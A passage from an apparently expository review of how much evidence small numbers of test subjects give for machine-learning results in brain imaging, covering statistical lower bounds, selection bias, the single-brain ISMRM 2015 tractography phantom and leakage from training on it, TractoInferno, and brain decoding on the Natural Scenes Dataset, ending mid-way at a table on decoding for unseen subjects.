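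Researchers can also estimate the between-subject variance from a similar model's results. If that model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across fifty people, and the new model scored 0.87 on one person, it would be reasonable to guess that the new model's average is within about 0.10 of 0.87. Most readers probably do something like this informally. But the evidence about variation then comes from the other fifty people, and it applies only if the new model fails on the same sorts of brains to about the same degree.

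### How much a run of successes guarantees

Some tests have a yes-or-no result, such as whether a segmentation is good enough for a surgeon to use. If a model succeeds on a proportion $p$ of people, the probability that it succeeds on all $n$ randomly chosen test subjects is $p^n$. The one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\text{lower}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

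Any lower success rate would produce an unbroken run less than 5% of the time.

| Test subjects, all successes | 95% lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One success is thus compatible with a model that fails on nineteen people out of twenty. (As soon as one subject fails, the formula no longer applies and the calculation needs the full binomial distribution.)

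Medical statisticians use the same result to put an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a study has had. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive a limit of $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$ for $n$ patients, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They apply it to cisplatin, a cancer drug that was expected to cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients take a protective treatment with the drug and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate is now below 31%. That would be enough to justify a larger trial, which was the pilot study's only purpose. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut for larger samples, the rule of 3, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ for 95% confidence. It works well for 59 people,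 giving 5.1%, but for three people it gives 100%, while the exact limit is 63%.

The team has to define success before it sees the result. If it gets a Dice score of 0.87 and then sets the threshold for success at 0.85, the bound is meaningless.

Another lower bound needs no threshold. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, give a formula for the average of any score that runs from 0 to 1. With one test subject, the 95% lower bound is 0.05 times the observed score, so a Dice score of 0.87 gives a lower bound of 0.04 on the average. This holds because scores can't be negative, so at most one person in twenty can score twenty times the average or more. For larger samples, Learned-Miller and Thomas only conjectured that their bound always holds, but Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for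 Small Samples*, proved that a related family of bounds does. Anyone would expect a model that scores 0.87 on a random person to average much more than 0.04, but that expectation comes from experience with other models and other people.

In brain decoding, "success" often means that a decoder beat chance in a given subject by a statistical test, and such tests give false positives. Fries and Maris allow for this, using a method from Friston, Holmes and Worsley (1999), in *How Many Subjects Constitute a Study?*, who separated claims about what is typical of a population from claims about its average. If a proportion $\gamma$ of people really show the effect, and the test always detects it but also gives a false positive in 5% of the others, then the lower bound solves

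$$0.05 = (0.05 + 0.95\,\gamma)^n.$$

For one subject the bound is exactly zero, because 5% of single-subject studies would find the effect even if nobody had it. The bound is 0.18 for two subjects and 0.34 for three. It takes five subjects to reach 0.5, which Fries and Maris consider the lowest useful value, nine to reach 0.7 and 30 to reach 0.9. With two or more subjects, a stricter test in each one barely raises the bound. Even with no false positives, the bound for two would rise only from 0.18 to 0.22.

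### Volunteers are not a random sample

These bounds assume that the test subjects are random, independent draws from the population the claim is about, which is rarely true in brain imaging. *Attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology* points out that psychiatric imaging studies often don't define a target population, in which case it isn't clear what a random sample would be.

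People who agree to a scan differ from those who don't. According to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, only 5.5% of the nine million people invited to join UK Biobank did so, and they were healthier and better educated than the general population. When researchers reweighted the volunteers to resemble the population, nearly all the associations they checked between demographic variables changed, and some reversed direction. So volunteering can distort both the sample's averages and the relationships a model learns from it.

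Choosing people by image quality can also filter out those in worse health. Ward, Cox and colleagues (2024) found in *Head motion in the UK Biobank imaging subsample* that, among 52,951 participants, those in worse health tended to move more in the scanner and were less likely to have complete data. The largest difference was for people with a past traumatic brain injury, whose odds of complete data were 28% lower, although the p-value of 0.009 did not meet the researchers' threshold of 0.001.

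Quality rules can exclude many participants. Peverill, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Data Quality and Bias*, applied common rules to resting fMRI scans from the 11,836 children in the ABCD study. One processing pipeline excluded 19% of the children before any limit on head movement was applied, and the strictest limit raised the total excluded to more than half. Exclusion was related to a wide range of behavioural, demographic and health measures.

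A researcher who needs one subject for a demonstration will naturally choose a scan with little movement and clear anatomy. That subject's $b_i$ in the model above is probably positive, so the score will tend to be too high, and scanning the same person again will give a similarly high score. The subjects may also not be independent, for instance if they are siblings or all work in the same laboratory.

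### Claims that one person can settle

A test on one person can refute a claim about everyone. If a company says its software outlines the hippocampus correctly in every adult, one adult on whom it fails is enough to refute the claim, even if a critic searched for that adult. The critic does need to check that the software caused the failure, rather than a corrupted file or a careless reference outline. One failure wouldn't refute a claim that the software succeeds in 80% of people.

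A success on one person shows that something is possible. Fries and Maris illustrate this by asking how many talking dogs would be needed to justify publishing a report. They argue that journals should accept studies of one animal because a second or third adds so little evidence about the population, and that this would cut the number of animals used by at least half in most such studies. Some brain-decoding researchers make a related case for studying a few people in great depth. The argument for testing one subject is strongest when the result was in doubt beforehand. For example, the first recovery of a sentence from someone's brain activity would be an important result even with one person, provided that the test rules out luck and leakage. Getting 0.87 on one brain with a new segmentation network proves very little, because many networks could already do that.

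If the true answer is known for one person, researchers can also see where a model goes wrong. Lohr and Werner (2026), in *Layer Selection in Feature-Based Losses Affects Image Quality and Microstructural Consistency*, trained networks to turn low-resolution diffusion MRI into high-resolution images, and tested them on five people for whom they had real high-resolution scans. Some networks were trained partly to match features that a second network, developed for photographs, extracts from an image. A grid-like pattern appeared in the output when those features came from the second network's deeper layers, but not when they came only from its shallowest layer.

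Five people are enough to show that the grid can occur, and comparing networks on the same scans indicates that the deeper layers are the likely cause. The same five people are much weaker evidence that the shallow-layer network avoids the grid. Even if they were a random sample, five results without the grid would still be consistent with it appearing in up to 45% of people.

Lohr and Werner show tractography for one of the five. The shallow-layer network's images produced some streamlines that the real scan didn't, which is a definite error that other researchers can look for. They also report that its streamlines were closer to the real ones than those of a network trained without the extra features. This compares two models on one brain, and the result could easily be reversed on another.

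### Enhancing ultra-low-field scans of four people

Portable MRI scanners can be used at a patient's bedside, but their 64-millitesla magnetic field is about 2% as strong as a 3-tesla hospital scanner's, and their images are blurry. Researchers have trained models to make these images look like 3-tesla scans. In *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured*, Khole, Handa and colleagues (2026) asked whether the fine detail in the resulting images shows the scanned person's own brain or is only plausible for a human brain.

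They trained diffusion models (which build an image by removing noise step by step) on two public datasets of people scanned on both low-field and 3-tesla machines. The Zenodo dataset had eight training subjects and the OpenNeuro dataset had 21, and each had two more held out for testing. They split the model's output for each held-out subject into bands from coarse to fine detail, and compared each band with that person's own 3-tesla scan and with a stranger's. They then looked for the scale at which the output no longer matched the subject's own scan noticeably better than the stranger's, and did the same for the raw low-field scan. Smaller numbers in the table mean that finer detail still matched the right person.

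| Held-out subject | Dataset | Raw low-field scan | Model output | Input passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sub-0048 | Zenodo | 5 mm | 16 mm | Yes |
| sub-0064 | Zenodo | 12 mm | 24 mm | No |
| sub-HYPE21 | OpenNeuro | 6 mm | 6 mm | Yes |
| sub-HYPE22 | OpenNeuro | 16 mm | 12 mm | No |

Khole and colleagues plot a curve for each person instead of running a pooled test. With four people this is the better choice, because the average output figure of 14.5 mm would hide the main pattern. On the Zenodo subjects the model lost personal detail that its input still contained, while on the OpenNeuro subjects it kept roughly as much as the input had. In all four, the finest detail in the output matched another person as well as it matched the subject.

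The researchers also changed the stranger, the threshold and the way they scaled image brightness, and mostly got the same result. These checks make it less likely that an arbitrary choice produced the result, but they don't add any test subjects. The wider audit of 24 training runs doesn't add any either, since the comparison was possible for only four of them. Because each dataset had its own models, each trained model was tested on two subjects. The results refute any claim that these models always recover true fine detail. If the subjects were a random sample, finding invented detail in two out of two gives a lower bound of 22% on how often the models invent it.

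Khole and colleagues compared each person's low-field and 3-tesla scans directly and measured the finest structure that the two shared. This was about 6.3 mm in eight people from Zenodo (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 7.2) and 9.6 mm in 11 people from OpenNeuro (7.8 to 18.8). A model can't extract information about a person that the input lacks, so any correct detail finer than this, averaged over the brain, would have to be inferred from coarser structure. The researchers consider this their strongest conclusion. It doesn't depend on any model or on the four subjects, although the millimetre figures are estimates from small groups, and another scanner would have a different limit.

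Khole and colleagues disclose that they had too few people for a separate validation set, so they used the two held-out subjects in each dataset for both validation and testing. They kept the checkpoint whose output was closest, pixel by pixel, to those subjects' 3-tesla scans. They argue that this should have made the outputs look more faithful to the right person, and so biased the test against their finding that the fine detail is invented. They accept that it may help explain two results in which the output did slightly better than the raw scan, one of them the 12 mm for sub-HYPE22. The leakage would have been a serious objection if the models had appeared to recover true detail.

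## Learned tractography and a benchmark that contains one brain

The most widely used benchmark for tractography contains one simulated brain. Its designers chose the streamlines and then computed the scan those streamlines would produce, so they know the right answer. Several groups now both train and test models on this phantom, and researchers disagree about whether the resulting scores are meaningful.

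### How a learned model traces a path

Most tractography software traces one streamline at a time. It starts at a seed point, picks a direction from the diffusion data there, moves about a millimetre, and repeats. It stops when the path leaves the white matter, turns too sharply or grows too long, then returns to the seed and traces the other half. If $s_t$ is the current position, $\alpha$ the step length and $\hat y_t$ the chosen direction, the next position is

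$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \alpha\,\hat y_t.$$

Classical tractography uses a fixed rule to choose the direction of each step along a streamline. Deterministic software follows the strongest diffusion direction nearby, while probabilistic software draws at random from the plausible ones. Learned tractography uses a neural network instead. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes in the diffusion data around the current point and around every earlier point on the streamline, then outputs a direction. The network in *TractoTransformer* (Waizman, Gusakov and colleagues) either chooses one of 724 directions spread over a sphere or ends the streamline.

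To train such a network, researchers need reference streamlines. At each point along a reference streamline, the network predicts the next direction, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. During training, every prediction starts from a correct position. When the trained network traces a new streamline, each step starts where the last one ended, so small errors accumulate. Renauld, Poulin and colleagues (2026) found in *A foundation for systematic analysis of transformers and RNNs for tractography* that the step-by-step error was a poor guide to the quality of whole streamlines. Researchers therefore need to score the complete set of streamlines for a brain, called a tractogram, which requires knowing where the streamlines should have gone.

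### Why living brains have no answer key

Nobody has that information for a living person. Nerve fibres are a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, and a voxel is a millimetre or two across, so each measurement averages over many fibres. Bundles also run side by side through narrow places and then separate again. The scan shows their shared direction there, but not which incoming bundle continues into which outgoing one. Two bundles have four ends, which can be paired in six ways, but only two of those pairs are real connections and the other four are false.

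This is common. *Prevalence of white matter pathways coming into a single white matter voxel* estimates that as many as 50–70% of the separate fibre directions found in the brain's voxels belong to more than one bundle. The estimate is a lower bound because it counts only well-known bundles.

Experts can clean up a tractogram by hand, but according to *Diffusion MRI with machine learning*, they often can't resolve the ambiguous cases and frequently disagree with one another. Dissection after death shows the large bundles, though it too has trouble where fibres cross. *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* describes tractography as "inferential, not photographic". A tractogram from a living person can be compared with another tractogram, but nobody can check either one against the real fibre pathways.

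### One simulated brain

In *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017) created a test scan for which the correct bundles were known. They took a high-quality diffusion scan of one volunteer in the Human Connectome Project (HCP), subject 100307, and ran tractography on it six times, which gave more than five million streamlines. From these, a radiologist picked out 25 major bundles, which together fill 71% of the white matter. The team smoothed the bundles, used them as the ground truth, and simulated the scan that a brain containing them would produce. They set the resolution at 2 mm and added noise, distortion and head movement to imitate an ordinary five-to-ten-minute hospital scan.

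The benchmark is the phantom of the ISMRM 2015 Tractography Challenge, to which 20 research groups submitted 96 tractograms. On average, a submission found 21 of the 25 bundles but only 36% of their volume, and it also contained 88 bundles that did not exist. The organisers then gave two deterministic programs the true fibre directions, free of noise, and the programs still produced at least 73 false bundles. One brain is enough to refute the idea that better scans alone would eliminate false connections from tractography.

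The phantom is weaker evidence about which algorithm is best. As Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge, they used tractography to make it, so it may favour algorithms similar to the one they used. A phantom made by another group, from a different person and with a different method, could rank the 96 submissions differently.

### How the scoring works, and what changed in 2023

The scoring software first assigns each streamline to one of the true bundles or marks it as invalid. The percentage of valid streamlines is the first score. The others compare volumes. If $G$ is the set of voxels that a true bundle passes through, and $P$ the set that the reconstructed bundle passes through, then

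$$\mathrm{OL} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \mathrm{OR} = \frac{|P \setminus G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{OL}}{1 + \mathrm{OL} + \mathrm{OR}}.$$

OL is the overlap, OR is the overreach, and F1 is the same as the Dice score. If a bundle occupies 1,000 voxels, and a model fills 650 of them plus 480 voxels outside the bundle, the overlap is 65%, the overreach 48% and the F1 score 61%. The software averages these scores over bundles, so a thin bundle counts as much as a thick one. Readers need to consider the percentage of valid streamlines alongside the other scores, because a model that traces only one easy bundle could produce 100% valid streamlines.

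The original software assigned streamlines to bundles by comparing shapes. When Renauld, Théberge and colleagues (2023), in *Validate your white matter tractography algorithms*, ran it on the phantom's true streamlines, the Dice score was 92% instead of 100%. They also found streamlines that looped back on themselves in 12 of the 25 true bundles. They discarded 5% of the true streamlines and, on each side of the brain, merged three bundles they couldn't tell apart into one, which left 21 bundles. In the new scoring, a streamline belongs to a bundle if its ends lie in the bundle's two end regions and it stays within a surrounding envelope, though a few bundles have extra rules. The cleaned true streamlines now score 100% overlap and no overreach.

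Most of the 2015 conclusions held. On average, a submission moved two places in the ranking of 96, though one fell by 13. Results for single bundles could change drastically. For example, the number of submissions credited with finding the posterior commissure, which is only a voxel or two thick, rose from 2 to 25. In the five years between the two papers, anyone who read the original results would have concluded that hardly any software could find it. The fault in the reference affected every score because the benchmark contained only one brain, whereas including many brains would have diluted its effect.

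In 2023, Renauld and colleagues left the simulated scan unchanged so that new results would stay comparable with old ones. The scan therefore still has some anatomical errors. The phantom's optic radiation lacks Meyer's loop, a bend in the human optic radiation, and one of the phantom's cerebellar bundles includes a branch that matches no known human pathway.

### Whether a model may train on the phantom

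Valentin Wegmayr and Joachim Buhmann argued against training on the phantom when they introduced Entrack, a learned model that also estimates how uncertain each direction is. They trained it on one HCP volunteer, subject 992774, and tested it on the phantom. They used a fifth of the roughly 1.7 million streamlines in that volunteer's reference tractogram, so the training set had about 340,000 streamlines from a single person.

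Many groups avoid training on the phantom's true streamlines by running another tractography program on the phantom and training on its output. Wegmayr and Buhmann object to this too, because both sets of streamlines follow from the same simulated scan. The two sets are therefore strongly dependent, and the resulting scores are too optimistic to count as evidence of generalisation. A valid test needs two independent brains, and the benchmark supplies only one, so Wegmayr and Buhmann conclude that the training data should come from real people.

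Models that follow this rule score lower. Yang and colleagues report that Entrack had 52% valid streamlines and 58% overlap under the original scoring. Entrack was also trained on one person and tested on one brain, so its result doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different person in training or testing.

Wegmayr and Buhmann met a related limit when choosing how much uncertainty their model should express, because most of the phantom's scores barely changed with this setting. They instead used two scans of a third HCP volunteer, looked for the setting at which the model's results on the two scans agreed best, and found a clear optimum. This is a sensible way to test how well a model withstands scanner noise, but two scans of one person contain no information about differences between people.

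Renauld and colleagues (2026) take the other side, and train, validate and test on the phantom. They argue that its simulated scan is too unlike a real one for a model trained on people to transfer to it, especially when the purpose is to compare settings. The phantom's errors give some support to this argument, since a model that had correctly learned Meyer's loop from real people could lose points for tracing it on the phantom. The test therefore can't show whether a low score for a model like Entrack means that it fails on new brains or only on simulated ones.

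They also concede that their phantom results should "not be interpreted as demonstrating generalization", and offer the phantom as a controlled setting for comparing network designs. That use is more defensible, but the training and test data share the same image, including its noise. The design that scores best may therefore be the one that memorises best, and a different design might do better on new people.

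So the two groups disagree less than it first appears. Both accept that results on the phantom don't show that a model trained on it works on another brain. The problem arises when a paper doesn't say this. Waizman and colleagues split the phantom's true streamlines at random, 80% for training and 20% for validation, and then scored the model on the same brain. A bundle contains thousands of nearly parallel streamlines, so almost every validation streamline has close neighbours in the training set, as happens when slices from one person's scan are split at random. They then compare the model in a table with others that never trained on the phantom's true streamlines, and conclude that it outperforms the state of the art.

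The table also lists Entrack with 65% valid streamlines, whereas Yang and colleagues report 52%. The higher figure may come from an earlier version, since Renauld and colleagues list a 2019 model by Wegmayr's group among those trained on the true streamlines. If so, the two figures labelled Entrack come from quite different tests.

### What the 2026 scores compare

Renauld and colleagues trained 177 models on the phantom, varying the network type, the step length, the inputs and many other settings. Their best model was a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the path so far. The table compares its results with those of other models under the 2023 scoring, with all figures in percentages.

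| Model | Training streamlines | Valid | Overlap | Overreach | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renauld and colleagues, best | The phantom's true streamlines | 96.5 | 91.3 | 9.3 | 91.0 |
| Waizman and colleagues | The phantom's true streamlines | 82 | 81 | 26 | 78 |
| Renauld and colleagues | Probabilistic tractography of the phantom | 93.1 | 62.4 | 17.8 | 68.7 |
| Renauld and colleagues | Deterministic tractography of the phantom | 72.6 | 47.4 | 10.4 | 57.5 |
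| Yang and colleagues | Probabilistic tractography of five HCP volunteers | 64.4 | 65.2 | 48.3 | 59.2 |

The 32-point gap between the F1 scores of 91.0 and 59.2 cannot all be attributed to training on the test brain, because most of it appears without any change of brain. When Renauld and colleagues replaced the true streamlines with imperfect ones from the same phantom, F1 fell from 91.0 to 68.7. Their models scored about as well as the streamlines they learned from. The probabilistic training set had an F1 score of 70.4 and the model trained on it scored 68.7, while the deterministic set had a score of 57.3 and its model scored 57.5. The deterministic model had trained on the test brain and still scored slightly below the model trained on other people, which scored 59.2.

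That leaves 9.5 points between 68.7 and 59.2, and at least four other differences could explain them:

- The "imperfect" training streamlines had help from the answer key. Renauld and colleagues kept only the valid ones, and for the two hardest bundles they searched along the known pathway. When they put invalid streamlines back until these made up a third of the training set, F1 fell to 63.3. Yang and colleagues had no answer key for their five volunteers, so they couldn't filter in this way.
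- Renauld and colleagues started their streamlines at the true endpoints and confined them to the true white matter. The 2015 teams didn't have this information, and the 2026 paper accepts that it may have raised the scores. Yang and colleagues placed seeds throughout the white matter.
- The networks differ in design, and one learned from simulated data while the other learned from sharper scans of real people.
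- Preparation of the scan matters too. In 2023, Renauld and colleagues found that leaving out one distortion correction lowered the score of a classical algorithm from about 64% to 57%.

A cleaner experiment would use a second phantom, made from another person by the same process. Researchers could train the same network separately on each phantom's true streamlines, score both models on the first phantom, and repeat this with several more people. Renauld and colleagues mention a 2021 collection of 99 simulated brains that might allow something similar, but it has no official scoring system. Until someone runs such an experiment, nobody knows how much a model gains from training on the same brain it is tested on. The gain is probably large when the training data are true streamlines, because the model can learn which part of that particular image belongs to which path.

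Groups that train on real people instead should leave HCP subject 100307 out of any training set drawn from the HCP, because the phantom's bundles come from that person. Otherwise the training set includes the test brain's anatomy, though in a different scan.

### Leaving a bundle out of training

Renauld and colleagues also ran an experiment that gives more information about what their models learn than the headline scores do. They removed one bundle from the training streamlines, trained a new model, and checked whether it could trace that bundle anyway. The scan was unchanged, so it still contained the bundle's diffusion signal.

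| Bundle left out | F1 with the bundle in training | F1 without it | Average F1 of the other bundles without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus callosum | 86.3 | 4.1 | 89.6 |
| Left superior cerebellar peduncle | 87.4 | 24.9 | 90.7 |
| Anterior commissure | 85.6 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

The corpus callosum, the thick band that joins the two halves of the brain, is the largest bundle in the phantom. It isn't especially hard to trace, since submissions to the 2015 challenge recovered more than half its volume on average, and most of them used classical software that was not trained on examples. The network found almost none of it, though it should have found a good part if it had learned a general rule for following diffusion directions. For the two smaller bundles, the researchers also placed ten seeds in every voxel where the missing bundle ends. The model still failed to trace the anterior commissure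 and recovered only part of the cerebellar bundle.

The models had evidently learned a set of routes. The hard part of tractography is choosing between true and false continuations where bundles meet, and a model that has seen only the true ones rarely takes a false one. The 96.5% rate of valid streamlines therefore doesn't show that the model could tell them apart in a brain it hadn't seen. Similarly, Renauld and colleagues think that the strength of these models is in reducing false streamlines, and that the training set must contain every bundle a user hopes to find.

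A model that is "memorising anatomy" may have memorised the routes of this phantom, which would be useless elsewhere, or learned the general layout of human white matter, which most people share and which would help a great deal on a new person. An experiment on one brain can't distinguish these. Either kind of learning could fail on a patient whose bundles a tumour has pushed aside, which matters because surgeons use tractography to plan operations.

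The paper also says that removing a bundle lowered the scores of all the others, but its figures give this little support. The average for the other bundles was 90.6 with nothing removed. It fell by one point without the corpus callosum and rose slightly in the other two cases. Retraining the network could easily produce differences that small, though not a fall from 86.3 to 4.1.

### TractoInferno and its test subjects

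The obvious remedy is to test on more people. Poulin, Theaud and colleagues (2022) published *TractoInferno*, a dataset of diffusion scans of 284 people from six sites, with reference streamlines for 30 bundles. They made the references with four tractography algorithms and checked them by hand. The dataset is split in advance into 198 people for training, 58 for validation and 28 for testing.

Yang and colleagues trained on 20 of the 198 and tested on all 28. Their model averaged a Dice score of 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points between people. An older learned model scored 58.0%. The best result, 69.1%, came from particle filtering tractography, a classical algorithm that uses maps of tissue types to guide its streamlines.

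They also tested generalisation across sites by training a second model on 20 people from a single site. It scored 62.7%, against 64.5% for the model trained on all six sites. The gap was about the same on test subjects from its own site (1.7 points) as on those from the other five (1.8 points). The single-site model therefore showed no sign of having specialised to its site, and training on more varied data may have improved scores at every site. However, each figure comes from one trained model, and another draw of 20 people could shift it by a point or so.

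Other groups have used fewer of the 28. Waizman and colleagues trained on ten people and tested on four because of limited computing power. On those four, their model's average Dice score was 0.628 and the best earlier model's was 0.612. *A Deep RL based Framework for Targeted White Matter Tractography* (2026) reports averages over five TractoInferno subjects, four HCP subjects and the one phantom. One of those HCP subjects, 992774, is the person Entrack trained on, so comparing the two models on those four would be unfair. *DDTracking* (2025) compares models more fairly by training every competing model on the TractoInferno training set before scoring it on the test set. *GenTract* (2025) uses the 28 as an external cohort for a model trained on HCP scans.

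Renauld and colleagues trained their models on 18 people, validated them on six and tested them on three. They deliberately chose one test subject who had been easy for classical tractography, one who had been difficult, and one from a site excluded from training and validation. By visual inspection, they found that the models reproduced most bundles in all three people but also produced stray streamlines in the brainstem, of a kind that had not appeared on the phantom. They call this part of the work a proof of feasibility, which seems right. Testing an easy case, a hard case and a new site is a good way to look for failures, but it can't measure average performance across people in general.

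The researchers used three subjects and reported no scores, although 28 subjects and a published scoring program, TractoEval, were available. They rejected the program after running it on TractoInferno's own reference tractograms, where a perfect match should score 100% but they got about 80% or lower. The software sorts streamlines into bundles by a partly random process, so two runs on the same data can give different results. It also scores only the bundles that passed quality control in each person, so difficult bundles tend to drop out and different people's scores cover different bundles.

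### Errors that more test subjects repeat

More test subjects would solve part of this problem. Random errors in sorting streamlines partly average out over 28 people and would do so more fully over 280, but errors in the reference that go in the same direction in everyone would remain.

Suppose a bundle occupies 1,000 voxels in each person, and the reference always misses 300 of them at the edges, where the fibres fan out. A model that traces the whole bundle perfectly has a Dice score of 2 × 700 / (1,000 + 700) = 0.82. A model that traces only the 700 voxels in the reference scores 1.00. Testing on more people narrows the confidence interval around each score but doesn't correct the ranking, so researchers become more confident that the worse model is better. This example is plausible because Renauld and colleagues found TractoEval's default settings strict enough to leave out streamlines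 that could be anatomically valid.

The reference can also favour a particular method. With 28 test subjects, the 4.6-point lead of particle filtering over the model of Yang and colleagues is unlikely to be due to the choice of subjects. But particle filtering is one of the four algorithms that produced the reference streamlines, so its lead may partly come from being compared with its own output. Adding test subjects would not remove that advantage.

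One check is to score the same models against several references. *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025) counts how many of each model's streamlines pass each of three plausibility filters. The models it proposes did best overall. This result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one filter, although all three could rest on the same mistaken assumptions about anatomy.

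Animal experiments can supply a reference that doesn't depend on tractography. Researchers inject a tracer into a living monkey's brain, where nerve fibres carry it along their length, and later map where it went. They can then measure a pipeline's error against that map, which they can't do reliably with 28 human volunteers whose reference is uncertain. *Mesoscale Brain Mapping* describes the IronTract challenge, in which teams tuned their software on one injection site in macaque brains and then applied it unchanged to another. Many pipelines failed where fibres branch, fan out or turn. Tracer data can't replace a human test set, because each injection reveals the connections of only one small area and macaque white matter differs from human white matter.

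## Brain decoding tested on a few heavily scanned people

In brain decoding, unlike in tractography, researchers know the right answer because they chose the picture or sound that the model must infer from the brain's response. Most studies of picture decoding use fMRI data from fewer than ten people, each scanned for many hours. Few researchers have tested whether a decoder works on a large group of other people.

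A typical decoder first converts a pattern of brain activity into features, which are numbers that describe the picture. Many decoders use features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. In retrieval, the decoder compares the predicted features with those of a set of candidate pictures and picks the closest match. In reconstruction, an image generator uses the features to draw a new picture. (Encoding models work in the opposite direction and predict brain activity from a picture.)

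fMRI is noisy, so decoders need many examples, and *Beyond the dichotomy between controlled and naturalistic paradigms* cites evidence that prediction improves as the training set grows. Pooling people is a poor substitute for scanning one person longer, because the fine layout of the cortex varies and a voxel in one brain has no exact counterpart in another. Researchers with a fixed budget of scanner time therefore often spend it on a few people.

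### The Natural Scenes Dataset

*A massive 7T fMRI dataset* (Allen, Naselaris and Kay, 2022) describes the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which most recent picture-decoding studies use. The researchers planned to show each of eight people 10,000 colour photographs, three times each, over 40 scanning sessions. Each person's set had 9,000 photographs unique to them and 1,000 common to all eight. Four people completed every session, and the others completed 30 to 32 because of summer absences and a scheduled scanner shutdown. The finished dataset has 213,000 trials and 70,566 different photographs.

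For each person, researchers usually train a decoder on responses to the 9,000 unique photographs and test it on responses to the 1,000 shared ones. The score therefore measures how well the decoder handles new photographs seen by a person whose responses it was trained on.

The eight people were also selected for the quality of their data. Allen and colleagues scanned 14 candidates, ranked them on the strength of their brain responses, their task performance and how still they lay, and invited the top eight. They report that data quality would have been substantially worse without this selection. Most decoding studies use only four of the eight, usually subjects 1, 2, 5 and 7, who completed all 40 sessions. An average over these four probably overstates how well the same procedure would work on four ordinary volunteers.

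### The case for scanning few people

Naselaris, Allen and Kay, who designed the dataset, defend their choice to scan a few people heavily in *Extensive sampling for complete models of individual brains*. They want a model that predicts how a brain responds to any picture. Natural pictures vary in so many ways that fitting such a model takes tens of thousands of examples. With too few, a researcher could mistake a response to yellow for a response to bananas. They argue that a complete model of one person's brain would come close to describing most people's, since the brain's map of the visual field and its face-selective areas recur across individuals and even across species. Researchers could check the model on a second or third person relatively quickly, because they would need only enough data to test it and adjust it for local differences.

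They concede that it "remains an open question" whether this kind of generalisation succeeds in cognitive neuroscience. They also accept that data from a few people can't show how the exact size or layout of brain areas varies across the population.

Smith and Little (2018) offer a more general defence in *Small is beautiful*, where they treat each person as a full replication. If researchers collect enough data to test an effect separately in each of four people, and find it every time, they have run the experiment four times. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and it has held up for more than a century. Smith and Little acknowledge that famous findings that have lasted don't show that single-subject studies are reliable in general. They think the approach works so well in vision science because measurements are precise and practised observers differ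 little.

Averaging over people can also hide what each of them does. Suppose ten people learn a rule by sudden insight, each jumping from 50% to 100% correct, the first after ten trials, the next after twenty, and so on. Their average climbs steadily over a hundred trials, as if they had learned gradually. Averaged brain maps can have the same problem. Gordon (2017) describes earlier work on one person, scanned for many hours over more than a year, whose brain networks had small features that group averages often obscure.

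A group average can hide strong evidence that many individuals have an effect. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, simulated 50 people from a population in which individual effects were positive or negative and averaged zero. With 500 trials per person, 32 of the 50 showed a significant individual effect, but the group average did not differ significantly from zero.

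### Four successes out of four

Ince and colleagues propose estimating how common an effect is instead of its average size. Researchers test each person separately and count the positive results. As in the bound from Fries and Maris, a proportion $\gamma$ of the population would give a true positive result, and 5% of the others would give a false one. The probability that a randomly chosen person tests positive is therefore $\theta = 0.05 + 0.95\,\gamma$.

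Suppose a team trains a separate decoder for each of four people, and all four decoders beat chance at the 5% level. If decoding worked in nobody, this would happen with probability $0.05^4$, or about once in 160,000 studies. So decoding almost certainly works in some people.

To estimate how many, the method starts from a prior in which every value of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After four positives, the probability of each value is proportional to $\theta^4$, so the most likely value is $\gamma = 1$. Ince and colleagues report 96% intervals. Here the interval runs up to 1, and its lower end is where $\theta^5 = 0.04$ (ignoring a tiny correction), which gives

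$$\theta = 0.04^{1/5} \approx 0.525, \qquad \gamma = \frac{0.525 - 0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.50.$$

Four successes out of four are therefore compatible with decoding that works in everybody or in only half the population. The prior raises the lower limit of this estimate considerably, by as much as a fifth success would raise the all-successes bound that Fries and Maris use.

Like that bound, the calculation assumes a random sample, which the NSD participants are not. It also assumes that each test has a 5% false-positive rate, which leakage would raise. Because $\gamma$ is the proportion of people who would test positive in the same experiment, an estimate from 40 sessions per person applies to people scanned for 40 sessions. A weak effect that appears in everyone after 40 sessions might appear in few people after one.

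The four successes come from four separately trained models, each tested on the person who supplied its training data. They support the claim that the learning procedure will often produce a working decoder for a new person who undergoes the same scans, but they provide no evidence that a decoder trained on person 1 works on person 2. Defenders of small studies are right that each person is a replication, though only of training and testing within one person.

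### Testing decoders on new people

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested one decoder on new people in *Toward Generalizing Visual Brain Decoding to Unseen Subjects*. They used fMRI scans of 177 people in the Human Connectome Project who had all watched the same four films. They paired one frame from each second of film with the average brain activity over the next four seconds, which gave 3,127 pairs per person. They held out ten people and 100 randomly chosen frames. The decoder had to pick which of those 100 frames a person had been watching, so guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

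| People in the training set | Accuracy on ten new people | Accuracy on people in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 79% |
| 2 | 2% | 84% |
| 20 | 15% | 83% |
| 50 | 29% | 83% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% |
| 167 | 45% | 82% |

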